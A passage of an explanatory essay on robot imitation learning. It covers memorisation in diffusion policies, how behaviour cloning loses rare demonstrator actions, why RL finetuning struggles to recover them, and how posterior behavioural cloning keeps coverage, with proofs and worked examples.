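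The narrow policy did no better on new observations. It still produced essentially one action for each, and for 58% of them, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 draws were valid.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, looked for memorisation on a real robot arm. They trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. To detect copying, they compared each movement the policy produced with the demonstrations, using the score

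$$1 - \frac{\text{distance to the closest demonstration}}{\text{distance between the two closest demonstrations}}.$$

An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5.

The diffusion policy scored close to 1 with the cup in its training positions. When He and colleagues put the cup between those positions, the policy closely followed one of the four neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. Even when they replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the arm performed a movement from the training data. They then built a lookup table that finds the most similar training image and replays its movement, and it performed as well as the diffusion policy on this task in 0.3% of the computing time.

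The experiment is strong evidence of memorisation, but only for one task and a small dataset. It doesn't directly show that a policy loses strategies, because the researchers recorded one demonstration per position to avoid giving it a choice. But small datasets are normal in this field. He et al. say that diffusion policies typically have more than 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations, and that developers usually keep training after the error on unseen data is high.

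Other work from 2026 is consistent with this. In *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, Mishra and Manchester (2026) calculated a diffusion policy directly from the demonstrations, without training. It was competitive with networks that take hours to train. *PAC-DP* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss, out of concern that a low training loss doesn't guarantee generalisation when demonstrations are few. It reports higher success than standard diffusion policies, particularly on small datasets.

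### Has the policy lost a strategy, or did the data never contain one?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple strategies in policies trained on common robot benchmarks. They sampled actions from flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, in situations where several actions seemed equally good. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around either side of it. When the robot was on the block's line of symmetry, every movement they sampled went to the same side. They also found no separate groups of actions in the other two tasks they examined this way.

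Pan and colleagues also replaced the policy's random choice with the average of 64 sampled actions. If those samples came from distinct strategies, averaging them should have caused the same failures as squared error. But success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a difficult tool-hanging task. They attribute the missing strategies to sparse data. Observations have so many dimensions that pairs of nearby recordings with conflicting actions are rare.

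Datres and colleagues suggest instead that the demonstrations contain little variety to begin with. They grouped similar observations and counted the distinct kinds of movement, or strategies, that followed. Push-T averaged between 1.0 and 1.1 strategies per state, and the other simulated benchmarks were at most slightly higher. On the tissue-grasping data, the same method gave about 2.3 when they used long enough movements, close to the true number of two.

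These results are inconclusive because the method needs several recordings of similar situations. If the operator passed through a situation only once, the method will find one strategy there, even if the operator might have used others. Nobody can ask the original operators what else they might have done, so the benchmarks can't show how much a policy has lost.

Chew Chia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a computer program as the demonstrator. In their simulation, a robot unloads four boxes from a truck, and the program randomly chooses which box to take and how to grasp it. The researchers could run the program repeatedly from the same state to see all its choices. They trained a diffusion policy on 2,000 recorded episodes, far more than most robot datasets contain. In one example state, the program could choose among four grasps, but all ten actions sampled from the policy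 used the same one.

Longer training made the policy drop more actions. Its success rate and speed were similar after 20,000 and 100,000 training steps, but its actions were more varied at 20,000. A developer tracking only success would have no reason to stop early. Wagenmaker and colleagues mention a similar pattern in language models, where a lower loss can come with overconfidence and make finetuning less effective.

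### When similar states fill the gaps

A neural network can recover a missing action if it treats similar states as one. If it can't distinguish 30 slightly different positions of the corn, one visit to each counts as 30 visits to a single state, and the chance of missing the tilted grasp falls from 90% to 4%.

This happened in Chew Chia and colleagues' four-interval test when they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The policy trained on one action per observation then spread its actions across the intervals as well as the policies trained on several, and it almost never reproduced a training action exactly. The same change occurred when He and colleagues trained a large network on points from a star-shaped outline. The network reproduced the training points when there were only 20, but learned the star shape when there were 100,000.

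More data helps only if it adds recordings of similar situations. A thousand demonstrations of other tasks may not help the robot grasp the corn, and the network can't apply a grasp to new states if that grasp was never recorded. The network also has to combine recordings from the right states. If the tilted grasp is useful only when the corn lies against the side of a bowl, a network that ignores the bowl will also use the grasp where it doesn't help. No study, including that of Chew Chia and colleagues, has established how much data a large robot model needs before it stops memorising.

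Memorising can also make a policy look more varied than it is. Pan and colleagues examined a simulated kitchen where the human demonstrators completed four chores in different orders. Over 1,000 runs, a deterministic policy produced about as many different orders as a flow policy did. The deterministic policy switched abruptly between orders when the starting situation changed slightly. A cloned arm could likewise use the middle grasp in one position and the end grasp in a position a centimetre away. Across many runs, the policy would try both grasps, and RL might learn that one works better. Best-of-N sampling would gain nothing from this variety, because all its candidates come from the same state.

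## Why can later training not recover an action the policy never tries?

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a missing action can prevent any improvement, using a task with one decision and three actions. In the corn task, the actions could be a level grasp ($a_1$), a grasp tilted left ($a_2$) and a grasp tilted right ($a_3$). One of the tilted grasps always works and the other two actions fail, but the learner doesn't know which tilt works.

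| | $a_1$ (level) | $a_2$ (left) | $a_3$ (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's probability | $1-4\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
| Reward in the left-tilt world | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward in the right-tilt world | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The demonstrator acts the same way in both worlds, so the recordings can't be used to tell which world the robot is in. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and there are five demonstrations. Each shows a level grasp with probability 0.96, so all five do with probability $0.96^5$, or about 82%. In that case, the cloned policy always uses the level grasp and never succeeds.

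The demonstrator succeeds only 2% of the time, so the clone has lost very little. The loss is typically small across the whole family of examples, because the result applies when the number of demonstrations $T$ is at most $1/(20\varepsilon)$, which keeps the clone's shortfall, $2\varepsilon$, below about $1/(10T)$. Behaviour cloning's guarantee of good average imitation therefore still holds. The clone loses far more in what it could have achieved through practice. In either world, a policy that always chose the right tilt would succeed every time. Running the demonstrator 149 times would give a 95% chance of seeing that tilt succeed at least once, whereas running the clone a million times would produce only failed level grasps.

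The proof allows the learner to use any method at all, including one whose final policy uses actions the clone never took. Since the clone's rollouts look identical in both worlds, the method must produce the same final policy in both, or the same mixture of policies if it makes random choices. Let $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the average probabilities that this final policy gives to the left and right tilts. It succeeds with probability $q_2$ in the left-tilt world and $q_3$ in the right-tilt world. These can't add up to more than one, so at least one of them is no greater than one half:

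$$\min(q_2, q_3) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In at least one world, the final policy therefore falls short of the best possible success rate by at least one half. The number of rollouts doesn't appear anywhere in the argument. (The published proof names $a_2$ as the best action in both worlds. In the right-tilt world it is $a_3$, but the conclusion is the same.)

One trial of the left tilt would have settled the question. A clone that occasionally acted at random would eventually try it, but the random actions would lower its success rate somewhat.

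This contrived example makes the learner's task easier in one respect, because the learner knows that exactly one tilt works, which a real learner would not. If the recordings had contained a right tilt, the clone would sometimes have tried it, and the learner could have identified the good tilt by elimination. A method that only chooses among the clone's own actions fails whenever the one good action is missing, which happens in 90% of five-run datasets. More generally, a learner cannot distinguish two tasks that differ only in what the untried actions lead to, unless it has information from elsewhere, such as a Q-function trained on other robots' data.

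### When the probability is small instead of zero

Neural policies rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. A network that chooses from a list of actions usually ends in a *softmax*, which turns scores into positive probabilities, and a Gaussian policy gives some density to every position of the gripper. The three-action proof, taken literally, therefore seldom applies to neural policies.

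But a positive probability can still be uselessly small. Suppose a policy aims for the middle of the corn with a bell-curve error of 5 mm. It will grasp 2.5 cm or more towards the end about three times in ten million. In general, if an action has probability $p$, then $N$ independent draws include it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$:

| Probability per draw | Found in 8 draws | Found in 32 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
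|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 29,956 |

For small probabilities, the number of draws needed is about $3/p$. Best-of-N draws require only computation, because the robot carries out just one of the candidates. But a diffusion policy has to run its network several times per candidate at every decision, so drawing the three thousand candidates needed when $p = 0.001$ could considerably delay the arm's movement.

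Best-of-N also depends on coverage earlier, while the Q-function is learning. Wagenmaker and colleagues train it on 1,000 or 2,000 rollouts of the cloned policy in simulation, and on 100 with the real arm. If the relevant state comes up once per rollout and the good action has probability 0.001, the action is missing from 100 rollouts with probability 90%, from 1,000 with probability 37% and from 2,000 with probability 14%. The Q-function must then estimate the action's value from the results of other actions. Drawing thousands of candidates doesn't fix this, and it increases the chance that the Q-function overrates a bad action.

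The practice needed grows much faster when a task requires several unlikely choices in a row. If a robot must make five choices, each with probability 0.1, it makes all five in one rollout out of 100,000 on average. At one rollout a minute, that takes about 69 days of nonstop practice. In the 400 to 1,000 episodes that Xu and colleagues used for each of their precise tasks, the chance of even one such success would be at most 1%.

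Choosing among candidates at every step would help greatly if the robot already had a perfect Q-function. With 32 candidates per step, it would find all five choices in 84% of rollouts. But the Q-function has to learn that the early choices are valuable, and if the only reward comes at the end, it can learn this only from successful rollouts.

The figure of one in 100,000 assumes that every choice is independent. Real choices are often linked, because once the gripper has started to tilt, the policy may be quite likely to continue. Many robot policies also choose several movements at once, which reduces the number of separate choices. The simulated Robomimic policies that Wagenmaker and colleagues finetuned with DSRL output four movements at a time.

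### How policy gradients treat a rare action

Policy gradients favour actions that the policy already takes, as in the earlier example where a decent answer crowded out the best one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general formula for a softmax policy with a separate score $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action in each state. Up to a constant, it is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} \ \propto\ d^{\pi}(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

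Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits the state, and the *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice there. The middle factor is the action's probability, so the score of an action with probability 0.001 rises 100 times more slowly than that of an equally good action with probability 0.1.

Suppose there are two actions, a good one that earns 1 and another that earns 0. If the good action has probability $p$, each update increases the difference between their scores by $2\alpha p(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 1$, raising the good action's probability from 0.1 to more than one half takes 8 updates. Starting from 0.001 takes roughly 500, nearly all of them while the action is still rare. The number of updates needed grows about as fast as $1/p$, where $p$ is the starting probability.

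Published results show similar delays. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Mei and others that softmax policy gradients can stay near a bad action for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) includes a proof that, on some problems, gradient ascent needs a number of steps proportional to the number of available actions to leave a poor region. This is consistent with the first result if the policy starts by giving each of $K$ actions probability $1/K$.

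These calculations use the exact gradient, which accounts for every action's reward. A robot has to estimate that gradient from rollouts. A rollout in which the policy takes the rare action and succeeds can produce a large update, but most batches contain no such rollout. If the action has probability 0.001 and a batch contains 100 rollouts, about 90% of batches don't include it. The policy learns nothing from those batches if success is the only reward and no other action can succeed. If another action earns a partial reward, the policy learns to use that action more, which makes the better one even rarer.

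*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses the term "sub-optimal policy saturation" for a policy that puts most of its probability on inferior actions. A policy can start out saturated or become so through noisy updates during training. With the usual gradient estimator, it then needs a very large amount of experience to escape. The paper's alternative estimator uses noise in the rewards and errors in the estimated values to spread the policy's probability across actions again.

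A neural network doesn't keep a separate score for every state, so the formula describes it only roughly. This can help, because if the tilted grasp succeeds with the corn in one place, the update may also make the grasp more likely in other places, including those where the policy would almost never have tried it. But RL can reinforce the grasp only if the policy tries it often enough somewhere to succeed.

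### Why steering a frozen policy cannot add actions

DSRL can only choose the frozen diffusion policy's starting vector, so it cannot produce a left tilt if no starting vector leads to one.

This limit is harder to overcome than the policy-gradient limit. In the three-action task, if every starting vector led to the level grasp, every choice of vector would earn zero reward in both worlds, so even an algorithm that explored the vectors perfectly would learn nothing about the tilts.

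DSRL has an advantage over best-of-N when an action is rare but reachable. Suppose one vector in 1,000 leads to the left tilt. Best-of-N always draws from the usual random distribution, so it needs about 1,000 draws for each left tilt. Once DSRL has found the region of vectors that leads to the left tilt, the steering policy can choose from it on every run. DSRL still has to find that region, but it may do so sooner if nearby vectors lead to partly tilted grasps that do slightly better.

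Wagenmaker and colleagues say that DSRL works only if the cloned policy is "steerable", and they compare diffusion policies with *normalizing flows*, an older kind of generative model. A normalizing flow is invertible, so each action corresponds to exactly one starting vector, and every action can be reached by choosing the right vector. Diffusion policies don't guarantee this, and several vectors can lead to the same action. In Chew Chia and colleagues' truck-unloading simulation, ten samples from a diffusion policy all used the same grasp. If every other vector led to that grasp too, DSRL could adjust how the robot carried it out but could not switch to a different one.

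DPPO changes the diffusion policy's weights by reinforcing small random variations that turn out well, so the policy can move towards actions that the clone hardly ever produced. If grasps between the middle of the corn and its end all fail, there are no successful small variations to move the policy from one to the other.

### How training can lose an action it started with

Best-of-N always samples from the starting policy, so an action that was available at first stays available. A policy-gradient method samples from the policy it is training, and its updates can make such an action too unlikely to be sampled. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*, and it happened to REINFORCE in their single-prompt problem.

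In that problem, a softmax policy keeps a separate score for each complete answer. For any target shortfall $\varepsilon$ up to $1/64$, the rewards and starting probabilities are:

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $1$ | $1/6$ |
| Decoy | $1-3\varepsilon$ | $1/3$ |
| All others together (about $1/\varepsilon$ answers) | $0$ | $1/2$ |

At first, nearly all of the improvement comes from making the worthless answers less likely. This raises the scores of both good answers, but the decoy's score rises faster because it starts out twice as likely. By the time the worthless answers have almost disappeared, the policy gives the decoy nearly every time. The best answer is then only $3\varepsilon$ better than average, and the gradient multiplies that small advantage by a tiny probability.

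Huang and colleagues prove that before REINFORCE can settle within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the average number of draws it needs to find a best answer, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$, must at some step $t$ reach

$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t} = \exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big),$$

and the total number of steps must be at least proportional to $\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t}/(\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon})$. The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". The result holds for every learning rate $\alpha$ up to $1/5$.

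The theorem guarantees little for moderate targets. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its constants give a minimum of about one step. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the minimum is about 57 billion steps, but the decoy's reward is then 0.9997, so a policy stuck on it loses only 0.03% of the possible reward. The theorem is therefore strongest when the best answer is hardly better than the decoy. That small difference still matters if someone needs the best answer itself, and a collapsed policy is a poor starting point for finding it.

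A simulation in the same paper uses a wider gap. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of $1/16$, the decoy has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of $1/3$, and 100 other answers have no reward. REINFORCE needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99, with a long plateau on the way. Best-of-N would reach the same average with 47 draws from the starting policy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because best-of-N needs its draws every time someone asks the question, and a reliable score for each answer, while a trained policy can answer in one draw. Still, the best answer was easy to find before training, and the updates made it rare.

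### Why a penalty for leaving the starting policy does not prevent this

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained policy close to the starting one. The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the starting policy multiplied by $1/\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the trained policy's answers. The theorem holds for any penalty strength, including zero.

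A strong penalty would prevent the collapse, but it would also prevent the policy from reaching the target. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

$$\pi^\star_\eta(y) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}.$$

The starting policy gives the decoy twice the probability of the best answer, and their rewards differ by only $3\varepsilon$, so $\eta$ has to be large for the best answer to become clearly more likely. Huang and colleagues show that $\eta$ must be at least $\log 4/(3\varepsilon)$, which is about 46 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

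A penalty that weak barely discourages dropping the best answer. A policy that removed it entirely and kept the other answers in their original proportions would have a KL divergence of $\log(6/5)$, or 0.18. Dividing by 46 gives a penalty of about 0.004 in reward. The divergence is averaged over the answers the policy gives, so an answer it no longer gives hardly counts. The penalty favours the best answer more strongly as that answer becomes rarer, but the gradient multiplies this push by the answer's probability as well. The pull back towards the starting policy becomes significant only after coverage has collapsed.

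### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to keep the penalty strong but measure it from a reference that moves. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ becomes the new reference, and the policy then trains towards

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \ \propto\ \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}.$$

This scheme is called Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). If each round reached its target exactly, it would multiply each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The best answers would get the largest factor, so their total probability could never fall.

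In the earlier example with a best, a decent and a worthless answer, one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the best answer's probability from 0.100 to 0.097, while one exact APMD round with $\eta = 1$ raises it to 0.124.

After $t$ exact rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)}$, so 46 rounds with $\eta = 1$ lead to the same policy as solving the original penalised problem with $\eta = 46$, and no round makes the best answer less likely. The shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most $\log \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$, where $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ is the starting policy's coverage. If that policy needs six draws to find a best answer and $\eta = 1$, 180 rounds are enough to reduce the shortfall to less than 0.01.

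Real training only approximates each round's target. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough, then for most prompts the policy's probability of giving a best answer never falls below half its starting value. They also show that versions of several popular language-model training methods can meet this condition in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the allowed error shrinks. One of them, a simplified form of the policy-gradient algorithm PPO, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps in the decoy problem, up to logarithmic factors.

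The sufficient condition is demanding. For a six-draw starting policy, $\eta = 1$ and a target of 0.01, each round would have to end with a KL divergence of at most about six billionths from its own target. In the simulation, APMD worked with much less accurate rounds. It reached a reward of 0.99 in 2,911 steps when it reset the reference every 100 steps, and in 520 when it reset every 10, although ten steps leave each round far from finished. Frequent, rough rounds may therefore work better than the proof implies, at least on a problem this small.

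Some language model developers already reset the reference from time to time, as DeepSeek did when training R1. For robots, the theory is only suggestive. Its full guarantees apply to simple policies that adjust weights on fixed features. It also treats each answer as a single action, whereas a robot's early movements change which situations it meets later. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work.

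Resets also can't add an action that the clone lacked at the start. Each round multiplies existing probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. In the three-action task, the clone would still use the level grasp every time after every round. An action that starts at a probability of 0.001 can become more likely, but in the first rounds it would appear in only about one rollout in 1,000.

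## Can a policy keep the demonstrator's actions without performing worse?

The obvious remedy for a missing action is to let the robot act at random some of the time. With probability $\alpha$ it picks one of its $A$ actions, all equally likely, and otherwise it follows the cloned policy:

$$\hat\pi^{\mathrm{u},\alpha}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\pi^{\mathrm{bc}}(a \mid s) + \frac{\alpha}{A}.$$

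Every action then has a probability of at least $\alpha/A$ in every state, so $\gamma$ is at least $\alpha/A$. But the robot also acts at random in states where the clone already chose the right action, and in some tasks a single wrong action causes failure.

Suppose an arm has to carry a full cup across a table in 99 steps. At each step it can hold the cup level or tip it, and tipping it once spills the drink. The demonstrator never tips the cup, so the clone doesn't either. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the arm tips the cup with probability 0.005 at each step, because half of its random choices hold the cup level. It gets across without spilling with probability $0.995^{99}$, or about 61%. Keeping the success rate at 99% would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.0002. An action the demonstrator never took in some other state would then have a probability of 0.0001, and the arm would need almost 30,000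 draws in that state for a 95% chance of trying it.

### The limit on constant noise

Wagenmaker and colleagues state this conflict as a theorem. In their example, half of the rollouts start in a state like the cup task, where one wrong action forfeits the only reward. The rest start in one of a series of harmless states, where the demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions, one of which earns slightly more. Each harmless state is about half as common as the one before it, so however many demonstrations there are, some state in the series comes up about once in the dataset. With probability at least $1/(4e)$, or about 9%, that state comes up exactly once and the demonstrator takes the slightly worse action. The clone then never takes the better action there, so it can be taken only through the random choices.

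Let $\epsilon$ be behaviour cloning's error bound, $H^2 S \log T/T$, plus any further loss the developer will accept. If the noisy policy's average return must stay within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, and its coverage must hold for more than about 91% of datasets, then

$$\alpha \le 32\,\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma \le \frac{64\,\epsilon}{A}.$$

Constant noise can therefore provide coverage only up to about the level of behaviour cloning's error. A larger dataset makes this worse. It reduces the error, and with it the permitted noise, but there is still a state that the demonstrator visited only once.

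The theorem's constants make it useful only for very large datasets. Even for a two-step task, $32\epsilon$ is below 1 only with more than about 25,000 demonstrations. With fewer, the theorem doesn't rule out any noise level. For a robot with ten demonstrations, the cup calculation is more useful.

The missing action also matters less in this example than the published statement suggests. The proof shows that any policy limited to the clone's actions falls short of the best possible policy by at least $\epsilon/T$, whereas the statement says that no such policy can match the demonstrator. The demonstrator takes the slightly worse action half the time, so a finetuned clone would usually beat it even without the missing action.

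A developer could also add noise only during practice and remove it afterwards. The limit applies to the performance of the noisy policy, and best-of-N sampling can discard a random candidate if the Q-function gives it a low value. But a robot that spills the drink in 39% of its practice runs wastes a lot of practice, and if a beginner's policy already fails often, adding noise could leave it with very few successes.

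### Averaging over the possible demonstrators

Where behaviour cloning keeps only the most probable estimate of the demonstrator, *posterior behavioural cloning* (PostBC), the method that Wagenmaker and colleagues propose, averages over all the possible ones. Each possible demonstrator $\pi$ counts in proportion to its plausibility after the recordings $\mathfrak{D}$, which statisticians call its posterior probability:

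$$\hat\pi^{\mathrm{post}}(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim P(\cdot \mid \mathfrak{D})}\big[\pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

For a table of states and actions, this average has a simple form. Take one state, and let $n_a$ be the number of times the recordings show action $a$ there, $n$ the total number of visits, and $p_a$ the demonstrator's unknown frequency for that action. Under a uniform prior, the plausibility of a set of frequencies is proportional to $\prod_a p_a^{n_a}$. Integrating over all sets of frequencies that sum to one gives

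$$\int \prod_a p_a^{n_a}\, dp = \frac{\prod_a n_a!}{(n+A-1)!}.$$

The average of $p_a$ is the same integral with $n_a$ raised by one, divided by the original. Raising $n_a$ by one multiplies the top of the fraction by $n_a+1$ and the bottom by $n+A$. In the notation of the cloned policy, then,

$$\hat\pi^{\mathrm{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}.$$

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary recording of each action. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the two-outcome version in the eighteenth century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

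In the corn task, the recordings contain seven middle grasps, three end grasps and no tilted ones. The posterior policy chooses these grasps with probabilities 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, or 62%, 31% and 8%. The operator's true frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%, so $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 0.77. This result is lucky, because the 8% that the tilted grasp gets from the prior happens to be close to the true 10%.

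A robot has four actions, and the demonstrator takes $a_1$ on every recorded visit to a state. The next table shows the probability that each policy gives to each of the *other* three actions as the number of recorded visits grows.

| Recorded visits | Cloned policy | Random action 4% of the time | Posterior policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 1% | 14% (1/7) |
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 1% (1/104) |
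| 10,000 | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |

After three visits, the demonstrator might well have other habits, and the posterior policy tries them often. After 10,000 it nearly always takes $a_1$. Rearranging the formula shows how this relates to constant noise:

$$\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A} = \frac{T(s)}{T(s)+A}\,\hat\pi^{\mathrm{bc}}(a \mid s) + \frac{A}{T(s)+A}\cdot\frac{1}{A}.$$

The posterior policy is the clone with random actions added, except that $\alpha$ is $A/(T(s)+A)$ and so differs between states. In the four-action example, $\alpha$ is 57% after three visits to a state and 3.8% after 100.

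### What the extra randomness costs

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that the added randomness lowers performance only slightly because the clone may already be wrong where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain, so more randomness does no further harm. That can't be the whole explanation, because a demonstrator who took $a_1$ on all three recorded visits to a state may always take it there, in which case the clone is right and the random actions do harm.

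The rest of the explanation is that the policy is most random in states that it seldom reaches. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations and four actions. A state that every rollout passes through has 1,000 recorded visits, so the policy acts at random there 0.4% of the time. A state that one rollout in 100 passes through has about ten visits and 29% random actions, but these affect only 0.29% of rollouts. For a state that one rollout in 1,000 reaches, the figures are 80% and 0.08%. In general, if a rollout reaches a state with probability $w$, a random action occurs there in a share

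$$w \cdot \frac{A}{wT + A} \ <\ \frac{A}{T}$$

of rollouts. Rare states thus get a lot of exploration at no greater cost than common ones.

Adding this up over $S$ states and $H$ steps, with at most $H$ in reward lost each time, gives a total of about $H^2SA/T$. This is behaviour cloning's error bound with $A$ in place of $\log T$, which is too much if there are many actions. There is a further cost because the clone sometimes drifts into states that the demonstrator rarely visited, where the posterior policy is most random. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore use the posterior policy only part of the time:

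$$\hat\pi^{\mathrm{pt}} = (1-m)\,\hat\pi^{\mathrm{bc}} + m\,\hat\pi^{\mathrm{post}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{\max\{A,\ H,\ \log(HT)\}}.$$

In the cup task with 1,000 demonstrations, the unmixed posterior policy tips the cup with probability 1/1,002 at each step and completes 91% of runs. With $m = 1/99$, the mixture tips the cup 99 times less often and completes 99.9%. If the demonstrator visited a two-action state once, the mixture gives the unseen action a probability of $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac1{99}$, or about 0.34%. Constant noise weak enough for the policy to complete 99.9% of runs would give that action a probability of 0.001%, 334 times less.

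### The guarantee

For this mixture, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove two things. Its average return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the order of $H^2 S\log T/T$, the same rate as behaviour cloning. And with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every state, action and step,

$$\hat\pi^{\mathrm{pt}}_h(a \mid s)\ \gtrsim\ \min\left\{\frac{\pi^\beta_h(a \mid s)}{(A+H+\ell)\,\log(SH/\delta)},\ \frac{1}{(A+H+\ell)(A+\ell)}\right\}, \qquad \ell = \log(HT).$$

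If we ignore logarithms, the bound gives $\gamma \approx 1/(A+H)$ for actions that the demonstrator takes with probability below about $1/A$. With 10 actions and 50 steps, the policy may need 60 times as many draws as the demonstrator to produce such an action. For more common actions, the bound guarantees only a fixed minimum probability, so the policy may need up to $A(A+H)$ times as many draws, or 600 times as many in the same example.

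The proof splits on how often the demonstrator visited a state. If the visits were frequent enough relative to how rare an action is, the action very probably makes up at least half its true share of the recordings, and the posterior policy keeps that share. With fewer visits, the imaginary recordings still give the action a minimum probability. The weaker bound for common actions comes from states with few visits, because the recordings from a state with many visits will include its common actions.

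This guarantee is much weaker than the 0.77 that the unmixed posterior reached in the corn task. If the task takes 50 steps, $m = 1/50$ and the tilted grasp has a probability of 0.15%, one sixty-fifth of the operator's 10%. This is still much better than zero, but finding the grasp with 95% probability takes about 2,000 draws.

"The same rate" also allows a somewhat worse policy. When a task has many steps and few actions, the theorem requires more than one imaginary recording per action. The cup task needs about 23, which gives the mixture a success rate of roughly 98%, while the clone never spills. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that any loss relative to behaviour cloning is of the same order as behaviour cloning's worst-case error, although they describe the method as losing nothing.

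The theorem assumes that the number of states and actions is finite and that the demonstrator chooses each action based only on the current state and step. A person who tries the end grasp because the middle grasp just slipped violates the second assumption, unless the state includes the earlier attempt. Including more history in the state makes this assumption more plausible, but it multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer recordings for each.

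The uniform prior determines the formula for the policy, but the guarantee holds for any memoryless demonstrator, including one that the prior makes very implausible. Changing the prior changes how much probability goes to unseen actions. Someone who expects demonstrators to have a few fixed habits might add a tenth of a recording per action instead of a whole one. In the four-action example, each unseen action would then get 3% after three visits instead of 14%. The relative difference grows with more data. After 100 visits the figures are 0.1% and 1%, and the ratio between them continues to rise towards ten. An unseen action is rare under both priors, but the number of draws needed to find it depends heavily on which one the developer chose.

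### Why no method can cover much more

A different method might cover more actions at the same average return, but a second theorem by Wagenmaker and colleagues limits how many. In one example, there is a single decision among $A$ actions, and only $a_1$ earns a reward. One possible demonstrator always takes $a_1$. Each of the others takes one particular unrewarded action with probability $1/(4T)$ and otherwise takes $a_1$.

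Whichever demonstrator made the $T$ recordings, there is at least a 75% chance that they show nothing but $a_1$. A learner with those recordings can't tell which demonstrator it is copying. If it is to achieve coverage at least three times in four for all of them, it has to give each of the $A-1$ useless actions a probability of at least $\gamma/(4T)$. When the demonstrator is the one who always takes $a_1$, this wastes $(A-1)\gamma/(4T)$ of the reward. With one state and one step, behaviour cloning's error rate is $\log T/T$, and keeping the waste below $c\log T/T$ requires

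$$\gamma \ \le\ \frac{4c\,\log T}{A-1}.$$

(This short version covers learners that always return the same policy for the same recordings. The published theorem allows random choices and gives $c\log T/A$. Its constant is too small for its proof, but the order is right.)

The best possible $\gamma$ is therefore of order $\log T/A$, and PostBC's $1/(A+H)$ is close to that when the number of steps is no larger than the number of actions. For long tasks with few actions, PostBC's guarantee is well below the limit. With 10 actions and 400 steps, it is about 1/410, while the limit is more than 1/10. The example used to prove the limit has only one step, so it doesn't show whether long tasks require such a small $\gamma$.

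### From tables to arm movements

The table formula treats all actions as unrelated, so it would not work for a real arm. With 1,000 possible movements and ten recordings, the posterior policy would choose at random 99% of the time. The mixture would avoid that but give the tilted grasp a probability of about one in a million. A practical method has to assume that movements close to the recorded ones are more plausible than distant ones.

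Wagenmaker and colleagues start from a case with an exact answer. In some state, the demonstrator's movement follows a bell curve with an unknown centre $\mu$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$. The prior for $\mu$ is a bell curve around zero with variance 1. After $T$ recordings $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the posterior for $\mu$ has mean $\sum_t a_t/(\sigma^2+T)$ and variance $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+T)$. The clone uses the posterior mean as its centre and keeps the variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior policy has the same centre but a larger variance:

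$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+T}.$$

The second term is the remaining uncertainty about where the demonstrator aims. Suppose one unit is 2 cm and the operator's grasp position varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The added noise then has a standard deviation of 0.89 cm after one recording, 0.31 cm after ten, and 0.10 cm after 100.

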